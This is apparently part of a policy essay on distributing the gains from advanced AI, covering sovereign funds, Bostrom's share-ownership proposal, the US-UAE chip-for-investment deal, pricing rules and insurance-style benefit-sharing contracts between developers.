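The dividend has reduced poverty substantially for such a modest payment. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimated that it reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20–40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans it cut the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%, and without it about 15% of children would be in poor families instead of 10%. The effect has weakened somewhat since 2000 because dividends have not kept up with inflation. *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (Saport, 2017) reported that dividends kept about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015, the year before the veto.

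Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment, although economists often worry that people with a guaranteed income will work less. The share of people working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Every Alaskan gets the dividend, so they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. Based on studies of lottery winners and others, they would have expected the extra income alone to cut the employment rate by about 1.7 points. They think spending in local shops and services created enough jobs to make up for this. But the average family received only about $3,900 a year, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to an income they could live on.

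### Norway's spending rule

Each year, the Norwegian government uses part of its fund's value to cover the gap between public spending and non-oil revenue. The fund makes no direct payments to individuals. At the end of September 2026 it held 22.01 trillion kroner, according to Interfax's *Суверенный фонд Норвегии в III квартале получил отрицательную доходность* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion, some $400,000 per Norwegian. It invests only outside Norway and has 72% of its money in shares.

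The rule is to take around 3% of the fund's value a year, the long-term return Norway expects after inflation, according to the International Monetary Fund. In 2026 the government planned to spend 579 billion kroner, or 2.7%, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). That is about $11,000 per Norwegian, mostly spent on hospitals, schools and other services. For 2027 the government has proposed 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7%, as Solsvik and Wagner (2026) reported in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*.

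The 3% figure is a political guideline that any parliamentary majority could ignore, yet none has gone far beyond it for long. No single study settles why, but the design of the rule probably helps, since it limits the percentage and lets the sum grow with the fund. In the first half of 2026 the fund earned 1,753 billion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026), which is three times what the government planned to spend from it in the whole year. Politicians have been able to spend more each year while keeping to the rule. The rule also lets the government take more in a recession, when tax revenue falls, and the finance ministry tries to stay clearly below 3% in good years to leave room for this.

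Norway also depends less on its fund than Alaska does. Under the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, fund money was to cover 26.8% of budget spending, compared with more than half of state operations in Alaska. Norway had a working democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil in the 1960s, and a country setting up an AI fund can't acquire those by copying the spending rule.

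Norwegian parties still fight hard over the budget. In December 2025 a standoff with four left-wing parties nearly brought down the government. Solsvik and Fouche (2025), in *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall*, report that the final deal left out demands to phase out oil gradually and to divest. Planned spending stayed under 3%.

A long fall in share prices would be a much harder test. MojaNorwegia's *Norwegian government wants to amend the budget* reported that Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister, has warned that markets could take many years to recover from a crisis like that of 1973. If the fund lost half its value, 3% of what remained would be about 330 billion kroner. The government would be about 250 billion kroner short of its 2026 plan, more than a tenth of the budget, and would have to raise taxes, cut services or break the rule.

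### How governments empty their funds

Nauru, a Pacific island state of around 10,000 people, lost most of its fund without openly deciding to spend it. It put part of its phosphate income into a trust meant to support people once the phosphate ran out. Around 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion, much of it in overseas property. Governments then spent more than they earned and borrowed against the trust's assets to cover the difference. Bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks, made things worse. When Nauru couldn't repay its loans, a creditor sent in receivers in 2004 and the country lost its overseas property, including an office tower in Melbourne.

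A cap on withdrawals would not have prevented this, because pledging an asset as security is not a withdrawal. A fund therefore needs a ban on borrowing against its assets as well as a limit on annual withdrawals. Nauru also shows the danger of letting the politicians who need the money choose the investments.

How firmly the law protects each part of a fund also matters. Alaska's constitution bans spending the principal, and the principal has survived half a century of budget crises. The earnings are in a separate reserve that the legislature can spend by simple majority, and an ordinary statute sets the dividend formula, so lawmakers fight over those parts. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts and cap the yearly draw, because under the present structure the state could run out of spendable earnings while the principal was still worth tens of billions.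 The legislature would still decide what to do with the yearly draw, so the amendment would protect the fund but not the dividend.

An American AI fund would start with weaker protection than Alaska's. Congress would create it by statute, which a later Congress could rewrite. Protecting it in the US Constitution would require an amendment approved by three quarters of the states.

Cash dividends may help protect a fund, since people notice when their payment shrinks. Alaska's record supports this only in part. For ten years, lawmakers have paid dividends well below the formula amount, though they have not dared to abolish them and they pay more when an election is near.

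### How much control citizens get

These raids are possible because the government holds the assets for the public. Trammell and Ho's ranking by control also includes two extremes, philanthropy and "kill switches". The table shows the full ranking, with an added column on how people could lose the money.

| Design | What people get | Their control over the capital | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
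| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | None | Owners stop giving |
| Basic income | Cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies | A new budget |
| State-owned fund | Dividends or public services | They elect the politicians who also vote the fund's shares | The government spends the returns on something else |
| Personal capital | Shares in their own names | They vote the shares and collect the dividends | They sell the shares, or the state taxes or seizes them |
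| Personal capital with "kill switches" | Machines as well as a legal claim | They can direct, stop or destroy the equipment | Somebody takes or disables the switch |

Trammell and Ho include the kill switch to show what full control would look like, though they accept that a system for destroying critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. Workers have long been able to stop production by going on strike, which may be part of why democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution. If robots did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, but people who could switch off some of the robots would have similar power.

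A government could also give people cash and let those who want the security of owning shares buy them. Trammell and Ho give reasons why it might hand out capital instead. People may save too little, especially if they have always relied on wages. Concentrated ownership can also harm everyone else, for instance if a few people own enough autonomous drones to threaten the rest. And investing can be cheaper at scale, particularly when only large investors can buy into private companies.

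That last reason favours a state fund over personal accounts. Because people might save too little, personal accounts would need limits on selling. Without such limits, a citizen in debt could sell her shares in the first year and be back where she started, and ownership would gradually concentrate again.

People may also get less influence from shares held in their own names than the ranking implies. Most small investors hold shares through funds and leave the voting to the managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, according to research that Bostrom cites. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic state fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more say than millions of scattered accounts.

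### Letting everyone buy shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to share the gains without a fund. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies develop advanced AI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", with wider access and firmer guarantees, and says he isn't very confident in the proposal.

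The company's shares could come in several classes. In one illustration, anyone in the world can buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy shares with ten votes. The founders and other key parties might get shares with a thousand votes each. Any one country's holding might be capped at, say, 20%. To make expropriation harder, the company could spread its data centres over several countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys, so that the data centres would stop running if enough of those governments withheld their approval.

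The main argument for the model is that it relies on existing property law, which powerful people want to keep. A Chinese or Gulf investor with a stake in an American company has less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American government project, and supports this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that only Americans own, in equal shares.

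That small difference comes mostly from gains to people outside America who already have savings. Under either plan the poorest half of the world would own almost nothing. A global fund with equal payments would score 0, though Bostrom doubts that the people who now hold power would agree to a plan that inclusive. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and expects governments in many countries to tax some of the profits.

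A common fund that receives shares as donations or taxes moves wealth from the current owners to the beneficiaries, whereas a fund that buys shares does not. If a Kenyan pension fund pays $100 million for AI shares, it gets $100 million worth of shares, and it comes out ahead only if AI does better than other investors already expect. The purchase usefully insures Kenyans against being left out of a boom, but they pay for that insurance themselves.

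*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections. China limits foreign investment and controls its companies closely, and even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize a company that becomes all-powerful. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American bonds in large quantities, so they must expect the country to honour its commitments. This is rather weak evidence, since a government gives up far less by repaying a bond than by leaving a company in control of the most valuable technology in the world.

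The cryptographer Wei Dai objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that society does not usually tax people for creating such risks, and that punishing them afterwards for following the existing rules might be bad. He says his model is compatible with higher taxes on enormous fortunes, but not with rates approaching 100%. His promise to investors therefore limits how much a government could later redistribute, and that limit would matter most if AI made its owners extremely rich.

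### Owning the companies while regulating them

A government that owned AI shares would profit from companies it also has to regulate, and it might want to steer them as a shareholder too. Prospect suggests that this conflict may be why a 5% government stake appeals to Sam Altman, as an inexpensive way to protect OpenAI from rules that would slow it down.

The conflict grows with the fund's stake. Suppose regulators want to delay a model they consider unsafe, and the delay would reduce the value of AI companies by 10%. The $7 trillion fund, which would own half the industry, would lose $700 billion. At a 5% payout, each American would get about $100 less per year. If the fund owned 5% of the industry instead, each would get about $10 less. A politician could defend the smaller loss much more easily, but a fund with a 5% stake would pay each American only about $100 a year even without the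 delay.

Prospect cites Norway's continued licensing of Arctic oil and gas projects as an example of a country that won't act against its source of income. But this conflict of interest comes from the oil production that fills Norway's fund. The companies the fund invests in are all foreign, and Norway is not their main regulator. Its stakes are also small, about 1.5% of the world's listed shares spread over some 7,100 companies, according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). An American AI fund would create two conflicts, because the government would rely on income from the companies it regulated and also own shares in them.

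The government could reduce the conflict by owning non-voting shares or by having an independent manager vote its shares. Non-voting shares would remove the temptation to run the companies for political ends, but the fund would still lose money whenever a safety rule cut profits. With non-voting shares, the government would also give up the control that makes a state-owned fund different from a basic income in Trammell and Ho's ranking.

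A government can control a company without owning it. The United States owns no part of Lockheed Martin, but it is the company's main customer, issues its security clearances and limits its exports. Bostrom uses defence companies like this to argue that national security does not require public ownership. He also sees private ownership as a safeguard, because the company and the government can each block the other's plans, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government's approval.

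Wide private ownership has a similar problem. Bostrom wants politicians and business leaders to own AI shares so that they will oppose confiscation. But owning shares would also give them a reason to oppose a costly safety rule, and unlike a minister voting a public fund's shares, they would have their own money at stake.

Countries that don't host the leading developers face much less of this conflict. Norway's fund has a $65.4 billion stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth almost $12,000 per Norwegian, while the US government decides which chips Nvidia may export. Norwegians share in the profits without having to choose between dividends and safety rules, but they have very little say over the company or the rules that govern it.

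## How two-party arrangements work

Norway bought its Nvidia shares without needing anyone's permission. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also invests in American AI companies, but it wanted the chips themselves, which it could get only by negotiating with the US government. The resulting agreement is a useful example of a two-party arrangement because the US has published many of its terms.

### Chips in exchange for investment

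In May 2025 the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the first 1-gigawatt site, Stargate UAE. The builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

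In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* described a rule under which the UAE would match the value of the chip exports with investment in the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the country's total commitment to the partnership at $1.4 trillion.

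The agreement reserves computing power on the UAE campus for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and American companies will run the data centres. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reported a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which the Emirati company G42 would keep 100,000. The official announcement mentions no quota.

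On these terms the UAE is a customer and a landlord as well as a beneficiary. It pays for its chips, and Washington mainly gives it permission to buy them, which costs the US government almost no money.

The US approved the chip exports in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

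In July 2026 a new rule went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, buy advanced chips for use in the UAE without a licence. Other buyers, including most companies that the Emirati state owns, still need a licence unless they are added to the list.

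The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again, and the rule does not set out what becoming an American company would involve. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its status than to restructure the companies. US officials could also change the terms sooner without inviting public comment, as export-control law allows and as they did when they issued the rule. Saudi Arabia's position is weaker because it has only a licence, which the US can revoke for a particular product or user.

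| | Announced | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts on one site, starting with 1 gigawatt | First 0.2 gigawatts due by the end of the year; later phases will probably go to several sites |
| Chips for G42 | Reportedly 100,000 a year | Approval for 35,000 in November 2025, a first delivery by May 2026, and no licence needed until April 2027 |
| Chips for Humain | Hundreds of thousands over five years | Approval for 35,000 in November 2025 and a new plan for about 27,000, starting late in 2026 |

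The war with Iran has set back the Emirati project. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Officials now expect to spread the campus across the country and build some of it underground, according to The Straits Times, though G42 says work is going as planned.

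Saudi Arabia is also hosting AI computing for others. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan would serve an unnamed American client.

Few countries can offer Washington a trillion dollars of investment. Through the American AI Exports Program, the US government is preparing standard packages for many buyers. American companies form a consortium and propose a complete system, including chips, data storage, models and applications for particular industries. US officials then offer the approved packages abroad as what the US Commerce Department calls a "menu". According to Pillsbury, a law firm, approved consortia may get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to *U.S. Commerce Department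 Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher.

Consortia had submitted 78 proposals by the time applications closed in June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and officials had yet to review them. The benefits of approval go to the sellers. A country too poor to buy a package gains nothing unless someone lends it the money, and the Export-Import Bank had done very little such lending for AI by 2023.

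China also promises developing countries infrastructure and AI services through its Global AI Governance Initiative, which has "shared benefits" as one of its three basic principles, according to Dennis and colleagues. A comparable American effort, the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, pledged $100 million in 2024, while Stargate UAE alone is a $30 billion project.

### Companies that deal with governments

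A government can also deal directly with a developer. OpenAI has a programme for this, OpenAI for Countries. In November 2026 the company announced a multi-year partnership with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reported that ADNOC would use OpenAI's software to plan oil fields, combining geological data with drilling costs and expected prices, and that ADNOC expected some plans that used to take months to be finished in hours. Abu Dhabi's investment bodies signed separate agreements with OpenAI, partly to bring AI into public administration.

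Governments often back such deals even when companies sign them. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership and an assurance agreement drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to the UAE Embassy, the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The two companies also have a $1 billion digital project in Kenya, which includes a Nairobi laboratory to support local businesses that develop AI services.

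The price may matter more to a recipient country than any other term in the contract. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports AI from a foreign supplier with market power, and find that the country as a whole can end up poorer. Local firms that adopt AI consider their own savings, but not the fall in wages for the workers they displace or the fact that their payments for AI leave the country.

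Suppose call centres in a country pay $100 million a year in wages, and a foreign supplier offers AI that does the same work for $95 million. The call centres accept because this saves them $5 million. If the displaced workers then produce only $50 million a year in other jobs, the country gains that output but sends $95 million abroad, so its income falls by $45 million. If the AI cost $20 million instead, the country's income would rise by $30 million. In this simplified case, the country gains only if the AI costs less than what the displaced workers can produce elsewhere.

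In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the supplier charges both for each use and for access, and if a regulator caps one charge, the supplier raises the other. A government negotiating with a developer therefore has to look at the total price, because a higher annual subscription could cancel out a large discount on usage.

### Sharing through lower prices

A developer can share gains without involving any government, by charging its users less. The economists Schnidman and Korinek argue in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* that a laboratory that wants to benefit humanity can do more good by keeping prices low than by extracting large profits, even if it plans to use those profits well.

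Suppose a laboratory offers a service that costs it $20 a month per user, and 100 million people might use it. The most they would pay is spread evenly from nothing to $100 a month, so 40 million would buy it at $60 and 80 million at $20. The most profitable price is $60. At that price the laboratory makes $1.6 billion a month, and users gain $0.8 billion, because they value the service at $80 on average. If the laboratory gives away all its profit, people gain $2.4 billion in total. If it charges $20 instead, it makes no profit, but users gain $3.2 billion.

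The extra $0.8 billion goes to the 40 million people who value the service at more than it costs to provide but less than $60. At the high price they go without it, and giving them cash afterwards doesn't recover the benefit they missed.

Some people would still prefer the cash. If the laboratory divided its $1.6 billion equally, each of the 100 million would get $16 a month. Anyone who values the service at less than $36 would gain more from the $16 than from the lower price. These 36 million people probably include most of the poorest, who can't pay much for anything.

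Schnidman and Korinek propose charging less where need is greater. Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already vary their prices by country because it is profitable. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI developers could raise prices in rich countries to pay for cuts in poor ones, but note that some developers were reportedly already losing money at the start of 2025. Customers in rich countries could also move to a rival that didn't charge them extra.

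Lehr and Restrepo turn this into a pricing rule in Lehr and Restrepo (2025), *Price of Intelligence*:

(*P* − *C*) / *P* = *M* / *ε*

Here *P* is the price, *C* is the cost of serving one more customer, and *ε* measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. *M* depends on what the firm cares about. A firm that cares only about profit has an *M* of 1, which gives the $60 price in the example. A firm that cares only about the total gain to everyone has an *M* of 0 and charges $20. At an *M* of 0.5, the price is about $47. *M* can rise above 1 if the firm wants to protect workers, because a higher price slows the spread of AI and gives workers time to adjust.

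Lehr and Restrepo tested the rule on 525 American occupations. For each one, they assumed that a firm had an AI that could do the work at half the cost of labour. In every occupation, the efficiency gains from a price near cost far outweighed the harm from greater inequality. The exception was the very short run, when a firm that prioritised labour-market stability would charge more than the profit-maximising price. They conclude that taxing AI to protect workers can be a mistake, because a firm with market power already keeps its price up and its sales down. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) Their argument is weaker in a competitive market, where prices are already closer to cost.

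A laboratory that sells at the cost of serving each customer has nothing left to pay for training the next model. This is now the larger problem for companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing. Scarce chips also limit how many people it can serve. If the laboratory in the example had chips for only 40 million users, a price of $20 would produce a queue instead of 40 million new customers. Schnidman and Korinek would give research and investment priority over consumption because that raises growth, but a low price alone doesn't set that priority. They also warn that competition leaves companies spending too little on safety.

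Cheap AI makes only some things cheap. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that internet search is effectively free but housing and haircuts are not. Users also have no contract that keeps the model cheap, so the company can raise the price next month.

### Buying safety commitments

Under strategic benefit sharing, a state that leads in AI offers other states some of the gains, and in return they accept rules on dangerous AI instead of paying money. Dennis and colleagues explain that this incentive might be necessary because each state is tempted to ignore a safety standard while the others follow it, even though all of them may be better off if everyone follows it.

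Suppose 20 states are considering a rule. Each state that follows it gives up 10 units and provides 1 unit to every state, itself included. If all 20 comply, each gains 20 units and gives up 10. But a state that drops out saves 10 units and loses only 1, so every state is tempted to drop out. If the leading state gives each member a benefit worth more than 9 units and withdraws it from any state that breaks the rule, staying in becomes the better choice. The benefit might be cheap access to an advanced model or help in defending against cyberattacks.

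Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. The AI version would be an alliance of countries that develop AI safely and keep high-risk models away from non-members. The leading state might also pay others to stay behind it, so that it could slow down and do more safety work.

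The leader can choose how much access to give. It could offer a model that only diagnoses crop diseases, one that is a generation old, or a more powerful one that it hosts and monitors. These limits reduce the risk of misuse but make the offer less attractive. The leader can also punish a broken promise by cutting off access, but a state that has closed its own AI programme in exchange for that access would be vulnerable if the leader cut it off without good cause.

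The more a state has to give up, the more it will want in return. Cash or cheap access to AI may be enough to persuade a country with no AI industry to adopt a testing standard. China would probably want much more before it stopped its most advanced AI work, such as copies of the American models or a veto over how the United States used them. These concessions would give away power as well as wealth. Paying states to slow down could also backfire, because a state that expects payment has a reason to speed up first.

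The Gulf deals show that access to chips can secure commitments, but the published conditions mostly concern security. They cover who may use the chips and how to stop them from being diverted. Neither the May 2025 announcement nor the July 2026 rule requires the UAE to test its models for dangerous abilities or limits what it may train. The closest thing to a safety commitment is the section on responsible AI in the Microsoft agreement.

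### Speed, tailored terms and checks

Two parties can reach a deal without waiting for a hundred others. The UAE received its first advanced chips within a year of the announcement, and the July 2026 rule gives the US commerce secretary 30 days to decide whether to add another company to the approved list. By comparison, no global fund for AI has been set up yet. Deliveries under two-party deals still lag well behind announcements, however. G42's first approval covered about a third of the chips it was reportedly due to receive each year.

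The parties can also fit a deal to what each has and wants. The UAE had energy, land and money. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of it, so American companies can use the campus to serve customers across a large region. A rule that treated a hundred countries alike would not allow for an exchange like this.

Tailored terms can protect the weaker side as well. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in a Luxembourg data centre since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. Some Gulf officials are interested in a similar "digital embassy", which would keep their systems running abroad if an attack destroyed the machines at home. No Gulf state has one yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says it is a lot to ask of a host country, which would have to accept sensitive systems it can't inspect.

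The conditions in a direct deal can be specific enough to check. The United States has an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 is piloting a system that lets American partners see in real time who is using the American chips. The UAE Embassy, which is not a neutral source, says the system uses cryptography to track every piece of work on the machines. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, has described the system as voluntary. These checks all apply to the recipient, and the published terms give the UAE no comparable way to hold the United States to its side of the deal.

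### Who gets a deal, and on what terms

A state that negotiates alone may compete with its neighbours for the same favour. The UAE and Saudi Arabia received identical chip approvals in November 2025, but eight months later only the UAE got the better status, which now gives Saudi Arabia a reason to offer more. Park attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and clearer record on export controls.

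Poorer countries have much less to offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit sharing has become part of the rivalry between the United States and China, which pressures poorer countries to choose a side and concentrates power further. The rivalry can also help recipients, since a country that both powers want as a partner can ask each for a better offer. India could do this because it is one of OpenAI's largest markets. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that it might win terms that other countries could follow, and that regional alliances could give smaller states some of the same bargaining power. A state that has promised to cut ties with one side, as the UAE has with Chinese AI, can no longer seek competing offers from both.

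Strategic deals also go to useful partners, who are often rich. The July rule cites the UAE's military cooperation, its help in the conflict with Iran and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States as reasons for its new status. The embassy says its partnership will help spread American AI to other regions, and the campus may well serve customers in India and East Africa. Those customers would pay for the service like anyone else, though, and the profits would go to the companies that provide it.

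The best argument for strategic deals is that self-interest gets them done, while rich countries have mostly fallen short of their aid promises. But self-interest can also distort these deals. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business owned by the Trump family, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals, and before the November elections they said they would investigate if they won Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he did not expect the policy to reverse, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

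### Coercion

Dennis and colleagues warn that states that control AI could use it to extract concessions, as countries that control oil supplies do. The terms of a contract can also create dependence, for example by banning the recipient from developing competing models or requiring it to use only the provider's cloud. Dennis and colleagues cite the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto climate treaty. Some transfers of green technology under it came with restrictive patent and licensing terms, which made the technology harder for recipients to adapt.

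The UAE shows how this might happen. It cut its AI ties with China to get American chips, and in April its two main AI companies could lose their automatic access to those chips unless they become American. It has few alternative suppliers. No competitor yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm, which are also American, need the same approvals.

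Soliman argues that the Gulf states will gain independence over time, as they build an AI industry on their own energy and capital and use open models. The argument has some merit, because chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working if Washington stopped new exports, while a hosted model could become unavailable in an afternoon. But American companies will operate the campus, and the chips will need replacing within a few years, so the UAE's independence is partial. Coercion is less of a danger with ordinary AI services, because a country can fall back on open models that are a year or less behind the best ones.

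### The spread of dangerous capability

Sharing can also give dangerous people access to powerful AI. Dennis and colleagues fear that wider access to computing power would help malicious groups carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. When the Gulf deals became public in May 2025, Senate Democrats raised a similar concern in a letter to the commerce secretary, calling the announcements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls.

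The usual reply is that providers can share access instead of equipment. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. The Gulf deals combine the two approaches. Chips go abroad, but American companies will run the data centres, and the provider can track who uses the machines. American officials can also argue that if they refused, the Gulf states would buy from China on looser terms. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has had a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

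These controls are much better at catching an unauthorised customer than at stopping a theft or an attack. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base used by American troops. As the chips and models that the United States keeps there become more advanced, it will depend more on the UAE to defend them.

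## Why developers would sign, and what holdouts do

The UAE could offer Washington land, energy and money. Most beneficiaries have far less to offer, and a company that already leads the world in AI may need nothing from them. But no developer can be sure yet that it will lead, and one that fears losing has a selfish reason to agree to share the gains.

### Insurance against losing

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with two great powers. One will pull so far ahead that it controls almost all future resources, 10,000 units, while the other has 1 unit, and each is equally likely to win. If they agree beforehand to split everything evenly, each gets about 5,000 units whoever wins.

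The gamble is also worth about 5,000 units on average, so a power that cared only about its average payoff would have no reason to sign. Forethought assumes instead that both powers have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000, is worth the same to them. Utility is then 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser (the base-10 logarithms of 10,000 and 1). The average is 2, the utility of a guaranteed 100 units. Each power should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and the even split guarantees about 5,000.

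An even split suits both sides as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. A power with a probability *p* of winning has a gamble worth 10^(4*p*) units, which stays below the 5,000 it would get from the split until *p* reaches about 92%. The deal is also fairly resistant to overconfidence, since both powers would still prefer to split if each believed it had a 90% chance of winning.

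These figures depend heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. If they dislike it less, so that utility is the square root of resources, the gamble at even odds is worth about 2,550 units, and the even split suits both sides only when each has between about a 30% and 70% chance of winning. An investor with equal stakes in every leading laboratory hardly needs the insurance, because they do about as well whichever one wins. Governments, founders and employees should have a stronger motive to insure, because most of what they care about depends on one contender.

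### Why the gain shrinks as a leader emerges

The gain from a deal is the 10,000 units minus what the two gambles are worth to the powers that hold them.

| Leader's chance of winning | Worth of the leader's gamble | Worth of the other's gamble | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

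A leader with a 99% chance of winning will sign only if it gets at least 91% of everything. Suppose the powers are equally likely to win today but expect one of them to have a 90% chance by next year, without knowing which. The gain from a deal will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever one it is. Forethought shows more generally that the expected gain only falls, even though the odds may move either way.

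A leader may still want to wait. Suppose one power has an 80% chance of winning and the two would divide the gain from a deal equally. Signing now gives the leader 5,789 units. If its chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year, the same rule would then give it 5,308 or 6,989, a prospect worth about 6,091 to it today. Waiting is worth only 3,759 to the weaker power. These two values add up to 9,850, less than the 10,000 units a deal today would divide, so both powers would prefer some deals to waiting, such as 6,150 for the leader and 3,850 for the other. Gomes reaches a similar conclusion for larger groups in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*. When a deal among everyone is efficient, bargaining in his model does not stall.

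By the same arithmetic, if both sides in this example are certain of a deal next year, they lose only 150 units out of 10,000 by waiting. The much larger losses in the table assume that no deal ever happens, so the main danger in waiting is that one side wins before they sign.

### Five developers, one pool or ten contracts

Suppose five equal developers have the same utility, and each has a one-in-five chance of winning the 10,000 units. Alone, each has a gamble worth 10,000^0.2, or about 6 units. If two of them insure each other, each has a 40% chance of getting 5,000 units, and that gamble is worth 5,000^0.4, or about 30 units. Each further member makes the insurance much more valuable.

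| Developers in the group | Worth to each member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 130 |
| 4 | 523 |
| 5 | 2,000 |

Two-party contracts can produce the same payoffs as the five-way pool. Five developers form ten pairs. If every pair signs a contract that if either developer wins, it pays the other 2,000 units, the winner pays its four rivals 8,000 in total and keeps 2,000, and each rival receives 2,000. The two arrangements differ in how hard they are to negotiate, what a holdout can do and how they are enforced.

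The ten contracts work only if they all use the same figure. Two developers bargaining on their own would choose an even split, with the winner paying 5,000 units. If all ten pairs did that, the winner would owe 20,000 units but have only 10,000. Separate contracts therefore need a common rule, which a pool has from the start.

If one developer refuses to sign, the six two-party contracts among the other four still hold, and each of the four has a position worth about 500 units. A pool that requires all five members fails, leaving each developer with a position worth 6 units. A pool that goes ahead with four members does slightly better than the contracts, at 523 units each. The refuser's gamble is worth 6 units in every case, so it can't free-ride on the others' insurance.

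The fifth developer can, however, hold out for better terms. The four members would give it up to about 7,900 units rather than go on without it, while it would be better off with anything above 6. How they divide the difference depends on which side can wait longer. Enforcement also differs, since the winner owes one fund under the pool and four separate rivals under the contracts. By then, the winner may be too strong for either the fund or the rivals to make it pay.

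This insurance does nothing for most of the world, because a country with no chance of building the winning system has no possible winnings to trade. The developers could insure one another fully and Bolivia would still get nothing. Developers that promise outsiders a share must expect something else in return, such as public goodwill, less pressure for confiscation or rivals taking fewer risks in the race. Developers that promise nothing would also get those benefits, so each would prefer that the others make the promise.

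### Pledges that bind only if others sign

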